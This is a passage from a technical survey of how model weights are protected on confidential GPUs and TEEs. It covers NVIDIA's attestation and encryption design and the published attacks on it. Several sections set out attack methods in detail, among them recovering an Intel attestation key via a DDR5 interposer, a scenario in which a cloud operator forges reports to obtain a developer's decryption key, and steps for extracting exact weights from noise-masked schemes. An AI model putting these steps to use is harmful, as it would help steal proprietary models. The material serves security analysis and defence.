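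A GPU that passes the check is genuine and runs firmware that NVIDIA released. The check doesn't rule out bugs in the firmware, and outsiders can't easily look for them because most of the firmware is secret. Even NVIDIA's patents and a company talk differ on which of two security processors in the GPU sets up the confidential mode and signs the report. Gu and colleagues consider this discrepancy harmless because the customer has to trust both processors anyway.

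The two reports also depend on each other. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU's report contains nothing that identifies the CVM. The owner relies on the verifier to have checked the GPU that is actually attached, and on the CPU's report to prove that the verifier can be trusted. Someone who can forge the CPU's report can therefore pass off an unprotected GPU as a protected one. The TEE.fail attack exploited this weakness in 2025.

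In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) built a complete procedure for releasing the decryption key, using Intel TDX and an H200, a Hopper GPU with more memory than the H100. The owner checks the attestation report of a key server running in its own TEE, then gives the server the key and a policy listing which software may receive it. When the CVM starts, it sends the server attestation reports from the CPU and the GPU. If they match the policy, the server gives the CVM a signing key. A module in the CVM's operating system then hashes the program that will run the model and signs the hash. The server releases the decryption key only if this hash is also on the list. The operator carries the messages but can't read the key.

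The extra check on the program addresses a gap in many cloud services, which manage customers' programs with Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises programs across many servers. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a running CVM and act there as a root user. The CPU's encryption doesn't help, because the administrator is already inside the CVM. In *ENCLAVEX*, only the approved program receives the key, and the CVM's operating system blocks attempts to dump that program's memory. The hardware only protects the CVM as a whole from the operator, so protecting the program from an administrator inside the CVM depends on the CVM's operating system.

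### From the virtual machine to the GPU

The program in the CVM can now decrypt the weights. They are readable inside the CPU, but the memory controller encrypts them again with the CVM's key whenever they are written to the memory chips. The CPU doesn't let devices access a CVM's private memory, so the GPU can't fetch the weights from there, and the driver has to encrypt them a third time to send them to the GPU.

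When the driver loads, it sets up the keys for this by running a Diffie-Hellman exchange with the GPU, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. The operator could try to intercept the exchange and agree on a separate secret with each side, so the GPU also proves its identity with its certificate. The driver and an H100 derive 44 keys from the shared secret, and 32 of them belong to the copy engines, the units that move data in and out of the GPU. Each of the eight engines has four keys, because each direction has one key for ordinary programs and another for the operating system.

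The driver encrypts a block of weights with one of these keys and puts it in a staging buffer (NVIDIA calls it a bounce buffer) in CPU memory that the CVM deliberately leaves accessible from outside. A copy engine fetches the block over PCIe, decrypts it and stores it in GPU memory. The operator can read the buffer and record the PCIe traffic, but gets only ciphertext and the size and time of each transfer.

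The cipher is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key K. For each message, it also uses an initialization vector (IV), a 96-bit number that must never repeat under the same key. AES turns the key and the IV into a stream S of random-looking bits, and the sender combines this stream with the plaintext P using exclusive or (⊕), which flips a bit of P wherever S has a 1:

C = P ⊕ S(K, IV).

The receiver produces the same stream and flips the bits back. If the driver ever used the same IV for two blocks, the stream would cancel out:

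C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

An operator who knew one block, perhaps because it came from a published model, could then calculate the other. To prevent this, both sides increase their count by one for every message. This also stops the operator from replaying an old block, because its count no longer matches the receiver's. Each message carries a tag, a checksum that nobody can compute without the key, so the receiver can tell if anyone has changed a bit.

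In release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) warns that transfers fail once a copy engine has used up its IVs. A counter using all 96 bits of the IV would last over two trillion years at a billion messages per second, so the warning only makes sense if part of each IV is fixed and the counter is much shorter. Changing the key regularly solves the problem, but the release did not support this on Blackwell GPUs or in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. For the eight-GPU mode, NVIDIA advised restarting the CVM.

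Nertney and Mandakolathur write that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU "must be encrypted", but Gu and colleagues found exceptions. When the driver sends a command to the GPU's control processor, its content is encrypted, but the operator can read its sequence number and place in the queue. The commands that wipe memory are signed but not encrypted. Some of the signals that report a finished task have no protection, because the security processor that sends them can decrypt but not encrypt.

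None of these exceptions contains weights, but Gu and colleagues could not fully examine the path that the weights take, because NVIDIA's CUDA software handles it and the relevant parts are closed source. They saw this software fetch the copy engines' keys and call encryption functions from OpenSSL, a public library. This fits NVIDIA's description, but they still listed the path's confidentiality as unknown. The claim that weights cross the link encrypted therefore rests on NVIDIA's description and this indirect evidence. It looks possible to test the claim directly by loading a model with known weights and searching the staging buffer for them.

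### GPU memory is closed off, not encrypted

On an H100, the weights are in plaintext once they reach GPU memory. The processing blocks read them at full speed, as they would on any other GPU, and only access rules stop the operator from reading them too.

Most of the GPU's memory is in what NVIDIA calls the compute protected region. A firewall on the PCIe side blocks the CPU from reading it, and another on the NVLink side blocks other GPUs. The GPU's own units are also restricted. Once a processing block has accessed the protected region, any attempt to access memory outside it fails with an error. A faulty or malicious GPU program therefore can't simply write the weights to somewhere the operator can read. Only the copy engines can carry data out, and their hardware encrypts it on the way.

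The PCIe firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, the small memory locations through which a host normally reads and changes a device's settings. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register space with confidential mode off and then on. The number that returned a non-zero value fell from about 333,000 (7.94%) to 1,042. NVIDIA states that a few registers stay open so that the operator can manage the card, but does not publish what they contain. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to publish this because they could not tell whether any of the 1,042 would help an attacker.

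NVIDIA leaves the H100's memory unencrypted because the memory chips sit in the same package as the processor. An attacker can slip a recording device between a server's memory module and its socket, but reaching the connections inside a sealed GPU package would mean opening it, which would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA counts this among the sophisticated physical attacks that the design does not claim to stop. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has its memory chips outside the package, and according to NVIDIA's release notes, the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with them.

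| Where the weights are | Protection | Who can decrypt them | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk or cloud storage | Owner's encryption | The owner, and the CVM once it has the key | An encrypted file and its size |
| The CVM's private memory | CPU's memory encryption | The CPU, for that CVM only | Ciphertext or an error |
| Staging buffer and PCIe link | AES-GCM | The driver in the CVM, and the GPU | Ciphertext, amounts and times |
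| H100 memory | Access rules only | No key needed | Nothing through PCIe |

In the modes that NVIDIA had released by August 2025, one CVM has the whole GPU to itself. No other customer is on the chip to measure time slices or cause bit flips, so most of the co-tenant attacks described earlier cannot begin.

When the CVM shuts down, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before the host can access it again. The operator can cut the power at any time, but that only stops the service, which this design isn't meant to prevent.

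### Performance counters and debugging

The early architecture attacks read a GPU's performance counters, and an operator could do the same. In the full confidential mode, the hardware disables these counters. For developers who need them, NVIDIA offers the CC-DevTools mode, which keeps the encryption but leaves the counters enabled.

An operator could start the GPU in CC-DevTools mode without telling the customer. The attestation check would then fail, according to NVIDIA's release notes, but the customer has to run it. In the full mode, the GPU runs no work until someone marks it as ready, normally after a successful check. In CC-DevTools mode, the GPU is already marked as ready, so a customer who skipped the check would notice nothing unusual.

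The confidential mode also turns off JTAG, a connection that engineers use to examine a chip from the outside. Technicians can also reach a server through its baseboard management controller, a small separate computer used to repair and restart the machine remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur discuss this controller under side-channel attacks, although it is a maintenance interface and has little to do with unintended signals. They write that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block it from any path to a customer's data and otherwise let it read only the card's health. They do not list which readings this includes, but a card's health normally includes its temperature, and *Energon* used temperature and power readings to identify models.

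### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

A 140 GB model doesn't fit on one H100, so a customer who wants to run it confidentially on H100s has to use a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs of a server to one CVM. This mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves traffic between the GPUs, over NVLink and its switches, in plaintext. NVIDIA made that choice for speed, according to a company presentation that Gu and colleagues cite.

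Someone who tapped the NVLink connections between GPUs would mostly see intermediate results. These are the inputs and outputs of small sections of the model, and they would be much better for training a substitute than the model's final answers. If the serving software loads the weights onto one GPU and copies them to the others, the weights would also cross NVLink in plaintext. The tap would have to be physical and handle hundreds of gigabytes per second, which makes it harder than recording a PCIe link.

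Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has hardware to encrypt NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs serve one CVM with all their connections encrypted, and say NVIDIA "currently supports" it. But the release notes from the same month limit Blackwell to one GPU per CVM and describe this limit as temporary. The release notes are the better guide to what customers could use then. One B200, a Blackwell data-centre GPU, has about 180 GB of memory, so the 140 GB model would at least fit on it.

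Blackwell's other addition, which combines two industry standards, would remove the need for the staging buffer. IDE encrypts the PCIe link in hardware, and TDISP sets out how a CVM checks a device and then gives it access to the CVM's private memory. The GPU could then read the weights directly from the CVM, and the driver would no longer have to encrypt them in software. Besides the gain in speed, Gu and colleagues see a security benefit, because programmers now have to decide what to protect each time data goes through the buffer, and can miss something. But the CVM would have to trust the GPU more, because a compromised GPU could reach private memory that the CPU now blocks it from accessing.

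Direct access needs support from the CPU, the GPU, any PCIe switch between them and the operating system, and it has taken longer to arrive than the GPUs. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for encrypted PCIe links and device authentication in February 2026, and later versions are due to add more.

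In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that in Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, the protected area would cover a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 GPUs, their CPUs and the NVLink connections between them. This would suit the largest models, which need more than eight GPUs. The announcement is NVIDIA's own description of a new product, and Gu and colleagues' analysis covers only the H100.

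| | Hopper | Blackwell B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs per CVM | Shipped: one or eight | Shipped by August 2025: one. Described: up to eight | Announced: a rack of 72 |
| CPU to GPU | Shipped: encrypted through a staging buffer | Shipped: the same. Planned: direct encrypted access | Announced: encrypted |
| GPU to GPU | Shipped: unencrypted | Described: encrypted | Announced: encrypted |

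### AMD and Apple

AMD mainly supplies the CPU in this system. Many confidential NVIDIA GPUs run alongside AMD processors with SEV-SNP, including the one Gu and colleagues used in their experiments. AMD also makes data-centre GPUs, but its MI300X, introduced in 2023, had no equivalent of the H100's confidential mode. Also in 2023, AMD published SEV-TIO, its design for giving devices access to a CVM's private memory. Intel's counterpart is TDX Connect. SEV-TIO uses the same industry standards as Blackwell, so in principle it could work with any company's GPU that has the matching hardware.

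Apple took a different approach with Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 to answer requests too demanding for an iPhone. The servers use Apple's own chips and a reduced operating system, without the remote command line that administrators normally have. Before sending a request, the phone checks a server's attestation against a public log of approved software, then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it. The servers are supposed to keep nothing after answering. Apple also publishes the software for outsiders to inspect, including some of the firmware that starts the machine, whereas most of NVIDIA's firmware is closed.

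This design protects the user's secrets. Apple runs the servers and supplies the model, so it doesn't need to hide the weights from the operator. Locked-down servers probably also make it harder for a dishonest employee to copy the weights. But a developer who rents machines from another company needs protection like NVIDIA's, in which the owner of the weights decides when to release the key.

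## What does a confidential GPU still leak, and how has it been broken?

Confidential computing protects against a fixed list of threats, and NVIDIA's list doesn't match those of Intel and AMD, whose CPUs NVIDIA's confidential GPUs depend on. TEE.fail, an attack that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published in October 2025, exploited this mismatch. It used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to steal a key that lets an Intel CPU prove its identity, without attacking the GPU. An attacker with that key can persuade a model's owner to send the weights to a machine that isn't protecting them.

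### What the manufacturers exclude

In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against "basic physical attacks", but not against denial of service or "sophisticated physical attacks", such as opening the GPU's package to reach the memory inside. One stated goal is to prevent data or code from leaking through interposers, which are devices inserted into a PCIe or DDR memory connection to record the traffic. DDR is the usual type of CPU memory.

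Intel and AMD exclude this attack on DDR memory from their threat models. In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia, AMD, and Intel*, Goodin (2025) reports AMD's statement that SEV-SNP can help against someone who examines the memory chips offline, but that a device on the memory bus of a running machine is out of scope. Intel (2025) takes the same position. NVIDIA's goal relies on the CPU's memory encryption, which neither CPU maker promises will stop this attack.

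Customers could easily miss this exclusion. Goodin found that none of the three companies stated it prominently, and that NVIDIA had elsewhere claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". He also quoted Anthropic's statement, in a post about private chats, that the enclave "includes protections against physical attacks".

Neither of NVIDIA's lists includes side channels. The white paper discusses them only in relation to maintenance access and performance counters, and doesn't cover electromagnetic radiation, power draw or the timing of encrypted traffic. A customer therefore can't tell whether NVIDIA would count an antenna beside the server as a basic attack, a sophisticated one or neither.

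### Signals that encryption doesn't remove

A confidential GPU still multiplies unencrypted weights. Encryption protects data entering and leaving the chip, but the registers inside switch as they would on any other GPU. The leakage that Horvath and colleagues measured in *Kraken* should therefore exist in confidential mode too. Gu and colleagues studied NVIDIA's design independently but did not measure radiation or power, so their work can't confirm this.

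Confidential mode makes it harder to obtain the known inputs that correlation power analysis requires, because the operator can no longer read customers' prompts from the server's memory. The operator could open an account and send known prompts, but a busy GPU would mix them with other customers' prompts.

Encryption also leaves the size of each transfer visible, because AES-GCM produces ciphertext exactly as long as the plaintext, apart from a short tag. In Llama 3.2 1B, the query and output matrices each have 2,048 × 2,048 two-byte entries, or 8,388,608 bytes, and the key and value matrices each take up 2,097,152 bytes. Each of the model's 16 blocks has one of each matrix, so if the software copies one matrix at a time, the operator sees each size 32 times. A size reveals only the product of a matrix's dimensions, since a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix is as large as a 2,048 × 2,048 one, but the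 whole sequence of sizes would rule out most alternatives. Software that packs matrices together or cuts them into equal pieces would hide the individual sizes, though probably not the total.

The transfer sizes reveal some of the architecture but nothing about the weights' values, because two models with the same architecture and number format produce transfers of the same size. Once the model is running, prompts and answers also cross the link, and the timing of those transfers could reveal an answer's length, as it did in the co-tenant attacks.

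### What the independent analysis found

In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) and a 2026 paper, Gu, Stephen and colleagues examined six paths that data takes between the confidential virtual machine (CVM) and an H100. They acted as a hostile host and looked for anything they could read or change.

| Path | What the host can see or change | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
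| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Sequence numbers, lengths and queue positions | Guessing the type of command; reordering, repeating or dropping commands |
| Small transfers by the driver | How long each one takes | Telling large transfers from small ones |
| Reports of memory faults | When a new fault occurs | Little, because faults are rare |
| Shared CPU and GPU memory addresses | One command queue and its completion signals | Pointing the GPU to the wrong commands, though signatures should stop altered ones |
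| Wiping of memory | The commands and completion signals | Seeing when memory is wiped; faking a signal |
| CUDA programs and their data, including weights | Unknown | Unknown |

The commands leak the most detail. Each has a readable header that shows how many pieces of the queue the command occupies. Gu and colleagues found that when this number is greater than one, an observer can use it to identify the type of command with high accuracy. They recommend encrypting the headers as well.

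For the timing test, they recorded all 4,394 of the driver's transfers to and from the control processor during the life of one CVM, ranging from 8 to 4,096 bytes. Up to 256 bytes, size had little effect on transfer time, because most of the time went on handling the request. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. These are small housekeeping transfers, so the result doesn't show what timing pattern a weight upload would produce. NVIDIA could remove the difference by making every request take the same time, or obscure it with random delays.

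The two papers differ slightly on the risk from the exposed command queue. The 2025 paper says that the GPU's security processor would detect any altered command, so an attacker could cause at most a denial of service. The 2026 paper says only that the signatures "may still prevent" altered commands from running. Neither paper demonstrates an attack that bypasses the signatures.

None of these findings exposes model weights. In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that NVIDIA's design "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". That conclusion is fair for the five paths they could inspect, but they could not verify the sixth, which carries the weights. They also tested only a single GPU, because their server didn't support confidential mode with several.

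Gu and colleagues see a larger risk on the CPU side. The CVM holds the decrypted weights before they go to the GPU, and it can configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into the CVM also defeats the GPU's protection. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers and reviews since 2022 that found flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates, but not the one that TEE.fail exploits.

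### How repeated ciphertext reveals a secret

On the PCIe link, each encrypted message uses a new counter value, so sending the same data twice produces two different ciphertexts. The memory encryption on server CPUs has no such counter. Intel uses a method called AES-XTS, which turns a 16-byte block of plaintext P into

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T,

where E is encryption with a secret key and T is a mask that depends on the block's address. Nothing in the formula changes over time. The same data at the same address therefore always gives the same ciphertext, which is what makes the encryption deterministic.

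Suppose a program works through a secret six-bit number and, for each bit, writes a 0 or a 1 to the same block of memory. Someone recording the memory bus might see this:

| Write | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the ciphertext | 8F | 8F | 3A | 8F | 3A | 3A |

The secret must be either 001011 or 110100. An observer who knows any one of the bits, perhaps because the number always begins with 0, can use this ciphertext side channel to work out all six without breaking the encryption or learning its key.

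An attacker can extend the idea to more values by building a dictionary that links each ciphertext to its plaintext. Intel describes the attack this way and says it works on low-entropy data, meaning data with few likely values. Weights are a poor target because a block holds eight 16-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list. The program also normally writes weights once and then only reads them, so their ciphertext stays the same. Cryptographic keys and a network's intermediate results are more exposed, because the program keeps writing new values that depend on them.

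Intel's first enclaves, on PCs, did not have this weakness because they covered only a few hundred megabytes, which was little enough to encrypt differently on every write. Servers need to protect a terabyte or more, and encrypting that much in the same way would make memory much slower. AMD's Zen 5 processors stop the host's software from reading a CVM's ciphertext, but they don't stop someone from recording it on the memory bus.

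The H100 doesn't have this weakness because its memory isn't encrypted. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition does encrypt its memory traffic, so it may have the weakness, depending on whether that encryption is deterministic.

### Stealing the attestation key

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an interposer that sits between a memory module and its slot and works with DDR5, the current type of server memory. They built their set-up from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons, although an earlier paper had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. Two attacks published a month before, Wiretap and Battering RAM, had worked only on the older DDR4.

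The interposer monitors only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels. The attacker therefore also needs control of the operating system, to place the target data on that channel and make the CPU write it to memory at the right moment. Intel's TEEs are supposed to withstand a hostile operating system, so the interposer is the only part of the attack that Intel doesn't promise to stop.

The target is a small Intel program that certifies the keys used to sign attestation reports. It signs with ECDSA, a common signature method. For each signature, the program chooses a new secret number k, splits it into short pieces, and uses each piece to select an entry from a table. Programmers write this code so that neither its timing nor the addresses it reads depend on k. But the selected entry still passes through memory, and the attacker can tell from its ciphertext which entry it was, and so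 learns k piece by piece.

That is enough to calculate the private key d. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, with

s = (z + r·d) / k,

where z is a hash of the signed message and all arithmetic is modulo a known number. The attacker has the signature and the message, so once he knows k, he can rearrange the formula:

d = (s·k − z) / r.

Chuang and colleagues recovered the key from a single signature, on a machine that Intel's own checks rated as trustworthy and up to date. With this key, an attacker can approve his own signing keys and produce a valid-looking report for any software on any computer. Goodin notes that the computer doesn't need an Intel processor. Once the attacker has the key, he can remove the interposer.

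The researchers recovered signing keys from a program running inside a CVM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. This broke the CVM's secrecy, but they don't report recovering AMD's attestation key.

### A genuine report from the wrong GPU

A GPU's attestation report doesn't identify the CVM that is using it, so an attacker can obtain a genuine report from a confidential GPU in another computer and present it as his own. The random number in each request doesn't prevent this, because the other GPU can answer new requests too. The researchers did not extract any key from an NVIDIA GPU, and didn't need one for this attack.

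An honest verifier inside a genuine CVM would detect this, but the stolen Intel key lets the attacker forge the CPU report used to establish that the verifier can be trusted. Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, a tool for running applications in Intel CVMs, with a programming notebook and a language-model chat interface. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

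A server operator could steal a closed model from a developer who rents the server to run it. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and waits for proof that the machine is safe. The operator starts an ordinary virtual machine, whose memory he can read. He forges an Intel report that lists exactly the software the developer expects, and adds a genuine NVIDIA report obtained elsewhere. Both signatures are valid and all the measurements match, so the developer's key server releases the decryption key. The operator reads the key from memory and decrypts the weights.

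The attacker now has the exact weights, without having to record GPU traces, guess any values or run the model on a confidential GPU. The published demonstrations involved chats and other applications, not a closed model's weights, but the release of a weights key depends on the same two reports. Schambach and colleagues' procedure in *ENCLAVEX* also checks the program that runs the model, but that wouldn't help here because a module inside the CVM does the checking, and the CVM is fake.

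An attacker can take an Intel key from a server he bought himself, so better guards at the data centre wouldn't prevent the theft. But to use the Intel key against a particular developer, he must get that developer's encrypted weights and decryption key sent to a machine he controls. A dishonest cloud operator is well placed to do this, whereas an outsider would first have to break into the cloud company or pose as one.

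### The manufacturers' replies

NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, along with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk to its GPUs, and promised further details once the research was published. Relying on physical controls is reasonable, but citing TDX is odd because the attack works by forging TDX's reports.

Intel replied that full protection would significantly raise the cost of owning its servers, and that it was looking for a better compromise. It also told the researchers that it can't change how the memory encryption works with a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale. AMD says in its notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope.

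As an interim measure, the researchers suggested that software put 64 bits of sensitive data and a 64-bit counter in each 16-byte block, so that the contents, and therefore the ciphertext, never repeat. This doubles the memory the data takes up, which is tolerable for keys but a problem for anything large.

The practical response has mostly been to check where the hardware is. According to Chuang and colleagues, services that rely on TEEs have begun to require proof that a CPU is in a reputable cloud provider's building, or to accept only CPUs on an approved list. Secret Network, a blockchain service whose master key the researchers showed they could extract, limited its network to known operators after the earlier Wiretap attack. A developer could apply the same rule to weights by releasing the decryption key only to listed machines, so that a key stolen from an unlisted server would be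 of little use.

The drawback is that the owner must again trust whoever runs the building, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. A location check protects against strangers posing as a cloud company, but much less against the company's own staff. Goodin also raises the possibility of a government ordering a provider to carry out the attack.

### Attacks on models inside a CPU

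Researchers have also attacked neural networks that run entirely on a protected CPU. *HyperTheft*, by Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), uses the ciphertext side channel. As a network runs, it writes intermediate results to encrypted memory, and the pattern of repeated ciphertexts depends partly on the network's weights. The attack uses machine learning to turn a record of these ciphertexts into weights for a substitute network that does the same job. Many sets of weights can give similar answers, and the attack cannot determine which set the victim used.

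Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) got closer to the actual weights in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*. They attacked a model in SGX, Intel's older kind of enclave, where the operating system can see which pages of memory a program uses, though not their contents. Some activation functions calculate an exponential, and common software for this follows different paths for inputs of different sizes. The attacker changes one input x and watches for the point where the path changes. If this happens when the neuron's sum wx + b reaches known values c₁ and c₂, at inputs x₁ and x₂, then

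w = (c₁ − c₂) / (x₁ − x₂).

For instance, suppose the path changes at sums of 4 and −4, and the attacker finds that inputs of 3 and −1 produce those sums. The sums differ by 8 and the inputs by 4, so the weight is 8/4 = 2. In a small network with 11 inputs, the researchers recovered all the first-layer weights with an average error below 1%. They only partly recovered the weights in deeper layers, and only under particular conditions, because an attacker can't set the inputs there directly.

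*DNN Latency Sequencing*, which Park, Kong and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, recovers only the architecture. The operating system single-steps an SGX enclave, interrupting it after every instruction, and measures how long each instruction took. Convolution and normalisation run different code, so their sequences of times differ, and the number of repetitions in a loop shows how large a layer is. The attack was more than 90% accurate with each of three machine-learning libraries.

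All three attacks work by observing a CPU while it runs the model. In a confidential GPU system, the CPU mostly loads the model and starts the GPU's programs, which removes much of what they rely on:

- The intermediate results that *HyperTheft* needs stay in GPU memory, where the host can't see them even as ciphertext. The exception is a model that runs some of its layers on the CPU.
- The host can't watch which parts of GPU memory a program reads. GPUs also normally calculate exponentials with a built-in instruction that takes the same path for every input, and a language model's users choose tokens, not the numbers that enter the first layer.
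- Single-stepping remains possible on the CPU side. Gu and colleagues cite two attacks, TDXdown and TDXploit, that single-step Intel's TDX, the technology used for CVMs. Stepping through the code that launches each GPU program might reveal the order of the layers, but it wouldn't reveal the weights, because the multiplications happen elsewhere.

| Attack or analysis | Access needed | What the researchers recovered | Was the GPU's computation attacked? |
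|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail on Intel (Chuang and colleagues) | Interposer on a server's memory and control of its operating system | Key for forging CPU attestation reports | No |
| TEE.fail on AMD | Interposer on a server's memory and control of its operating system | Signing keys of a program inside a CVM | No |
| TEE.fail against NVIDIA attestation | Stolen Intel key and a report from another computer's GPU | False proof of GPU protection | No, the work ran outside the protection |
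| *HyperTheft* | View of the CPU's encrypted memory | Working substitute | No |
| *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* | Control of the operating system and the model's inputs | Close estimates of first-layer weights in a small network | No |
| *DNN Latency Sequencing* | Control of the operating system | Architecture | No |
| Analysis of the H100 (Gu and colleagues) | Control of the host | Details and timing of commands, no weights | No, only its communication with the CPU |

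## Can weights be protected by scrambling them on an ordinary GPU?

Confidential GPUs are mostly recent data-centre chips, so a company that puts its model on customers' phones, robots or office servers usually has to do without one. Many of these devices have a TEE on the CPU, but its memory is small. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives a typical size of 16 to 64 MB for TrustZone, the TEE on Arm processors. A single matrix of LLaMA-3 8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights, takes up 224 MB in the number format the paper uses.

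Partial shielding splits the work between the small TEE and the ordinary GPU. The GPU holds scrambled weights and does the heavy multiplication, and the TEE, which stores the secret scrambling pattern, corrects the result. The scrambling has to be simple, because otherwise undoing it would take the TEE as long as running the model. Since 2025, researchers have exploited that simplicity to break many of the published schemes.

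### Mask, offload, restore

TransLinkGuard, a 2024 scheme for language models, shuffles the rows of a weight matrix into an order that is kept secret inside the TEE. Suppose the real matrix W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the GPU holds it with the rows swapped. Multiplying the input (5, 6) by W should give 5 × (1, 2) + 6 × (3, 4) = (23, 34).

| Step | Where | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Mask: add random noise (1, 3) | TEE | (5, 6) + (1, 3) = (6, 9) |
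| Mask: swap the entries to match the rows | TEE | (9, 6) |
| Offload: multiply by the swapped matrix | GPU | 9 × (3, 4) + 6 × (1, 2) = (33, 48) |
| Restore: subtract the effect of the noise | TEE | (33, 48) − (10, 14) = (23, 34) |

The noise is there to protect the secret order. The GPU worked out the input (5, 6) in an earlier step, so the device's owner can read it. Without noise, he would see (5, 6) enter the TEE and (6, 5) come out, which gives the swap away. With two rows he could simply guess, but the matrix in LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 rows. (This noise hides numbers from someone who can read the GPU's memory; masking against physical measurement is a different technique.)

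The last step takes the most computation because the (10, 14) in the table is the noise multiplied by W. If the noise is fresh every time, the TEE has to do a multiplication as large as the one it gave to the GPU.

### The flaw in stored noise

A designer can avoid this by preparing a few noise vectors n₁ to n_K in advance and storing each with its effect. The TEE then mixes them in random proportions α:

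m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K, and so mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_K W).

Storing ten vectors reduces the memory needed per layer of LLaMA-3 8B from 224 MB to 0.7 MB, and the TEE's calculation time from 70 milliseconds to 0.23. In February 2026, Saini and colleagues showed that this shortcut reveals the secret order.

Suppose inputs have three entries and the TEE stores only one noise vector, which becomes (1, 2, 4) after shuffling. The attacker controls everything outside the TEE, so he can send it any input. He sends zeros a few times and gets back only noise, such as (2, 4, 8) and (5, 10, 20). Each result is a multiple of (1, 2, 4). Then he sends (1, 0, 0) and gets (3, 7, 12). Subtracting 3 × (1, 2, 4) leaves (0, 1, 0), and no other multiple leaves a single 1 with zeros elsewhere, so the secret order must move the first entry to second place.

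The full attack works the same way. Ten stored vectors can only produce noise in a ten-dimensional subspace of a 14,336-dimensional space, and about ten samples are enough to identify that subspace. The attacker then filters out the noise and sends one input for each row to find the row's new position. In the researchers' tests, the attack always failed when it had fewer samples than there were stored vectors, and always succeeded once it had as many.

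Recovering the secrets of one layer took about 6.2 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and 101 minutes for LLaMA-3.1 405B, using a single processor thread. At those rates, the 8B model's 32 layers would take a little over three hours and the 405B model's 126 layers about nine days. The reconstructed 8B model scored 82.34% on a test of school mathematics, the same as the original, and produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 under shielding. The attack recovers the exact weights, and it doesn't depend on the victim having started from a public model.

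Saini and colleagues attacked a simulation of TransLinkGuard that they built with stored noise, not a product. They argue that such a scheme would need stored noise to run a large model at a useful speed, and their timings support this. But a version that used fresh noise would not have the flaw they exploited.

Storing more vectors doesn't help much, because the attack time grows only in proportion to their number and a 128 MB TEE has room for at most 56 per layer of LLaMA-3 8B. To cover the whole space, the TEE would need 14,336 vectors. Storing these and their effects would take up about 1 GB per layer, more than four times the size of the matrix. Mixing a random subset of the stored vectors each time also fails, because the noise stays in the same small space.

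Fresh noise solves the problem but is much slower than stored noise. On a server with Intel's SGX, LLaMA-3 8B took 187 seconds to produce its first token from a 128-token prompt, compared with 3.6 seconds using stored noise. With eight requests at once, it produced 0.5 tokens per second instead of 18.6. The test software used one thread, so a better version would be faster. For the 405B model, Saini and colleagues estimate up to 32 seconds per token, but that assumes 32 layers. The model has 126, so at nearly a second per layer, each token would take about two minutes.

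A TEE could instead prepare noise vectors while the device is idle and use each only once. At the measured speed, LLaMA-3 8B would need more than two seconds of preparation and 2.4 MB of storage per token, so a 500-token answer would need more than 16 minutes of preparation and 1.2 GB of storage. Preparing many vectors together would reduce the time but not the storage.

### Finding the hidden tests

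The same shortcut also weakens protection against false results, which someone who controls the GPU could return to change the model's answers. Soter (2022) and TSQP (2025), two schemes that hide weights by multiplying them by secret numbers, guard against this by mixing test inputs with the real ones. The TEE already has the correct result for each test and stops if the GPU returns a different one.

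Soter produces new tests with little computation by mixing ten stored vectors in random proportions. An attacker can find the space of possible tests by recording two collections of traffic from different requests and working out which space they share, because the genuine data differs between them but the tests come from the same ten vectors. The attacker can then recognise each test, answer it correctly and falsify everything else.

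Saini and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulation of Soter that used random numbers in place of a model's intermediate results. Real results may have patterns in common, which could make the tests harder to separate from them. Saini and colleagues included TSQP because it uses the same mechanism, but did not test it. This attack doesn't reveal any weights by itself, but it could help a thief, because the attack on TransLinkGuard feeds the TEE false inputs that a working check might catch.

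### Weights that keep their direction

Other attacks ignore the noise and look only at the disguised weights. Each column of a matrix has a length and a direction, like an arrow. Multiplying a column by a secret number changes its length, and shuffling the columns changes their order, but neither changes a column's direction. If the company fine-tuned its model from a public one, each column still points in almost the same direction as the matching column in the public model.

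Suppose a public column is (3, 4), fine-tuning changes it to (3.1, 3.9), and the disguise doubles it to (6.2, 7.8). The usual measure of how closely two directions agree is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|),

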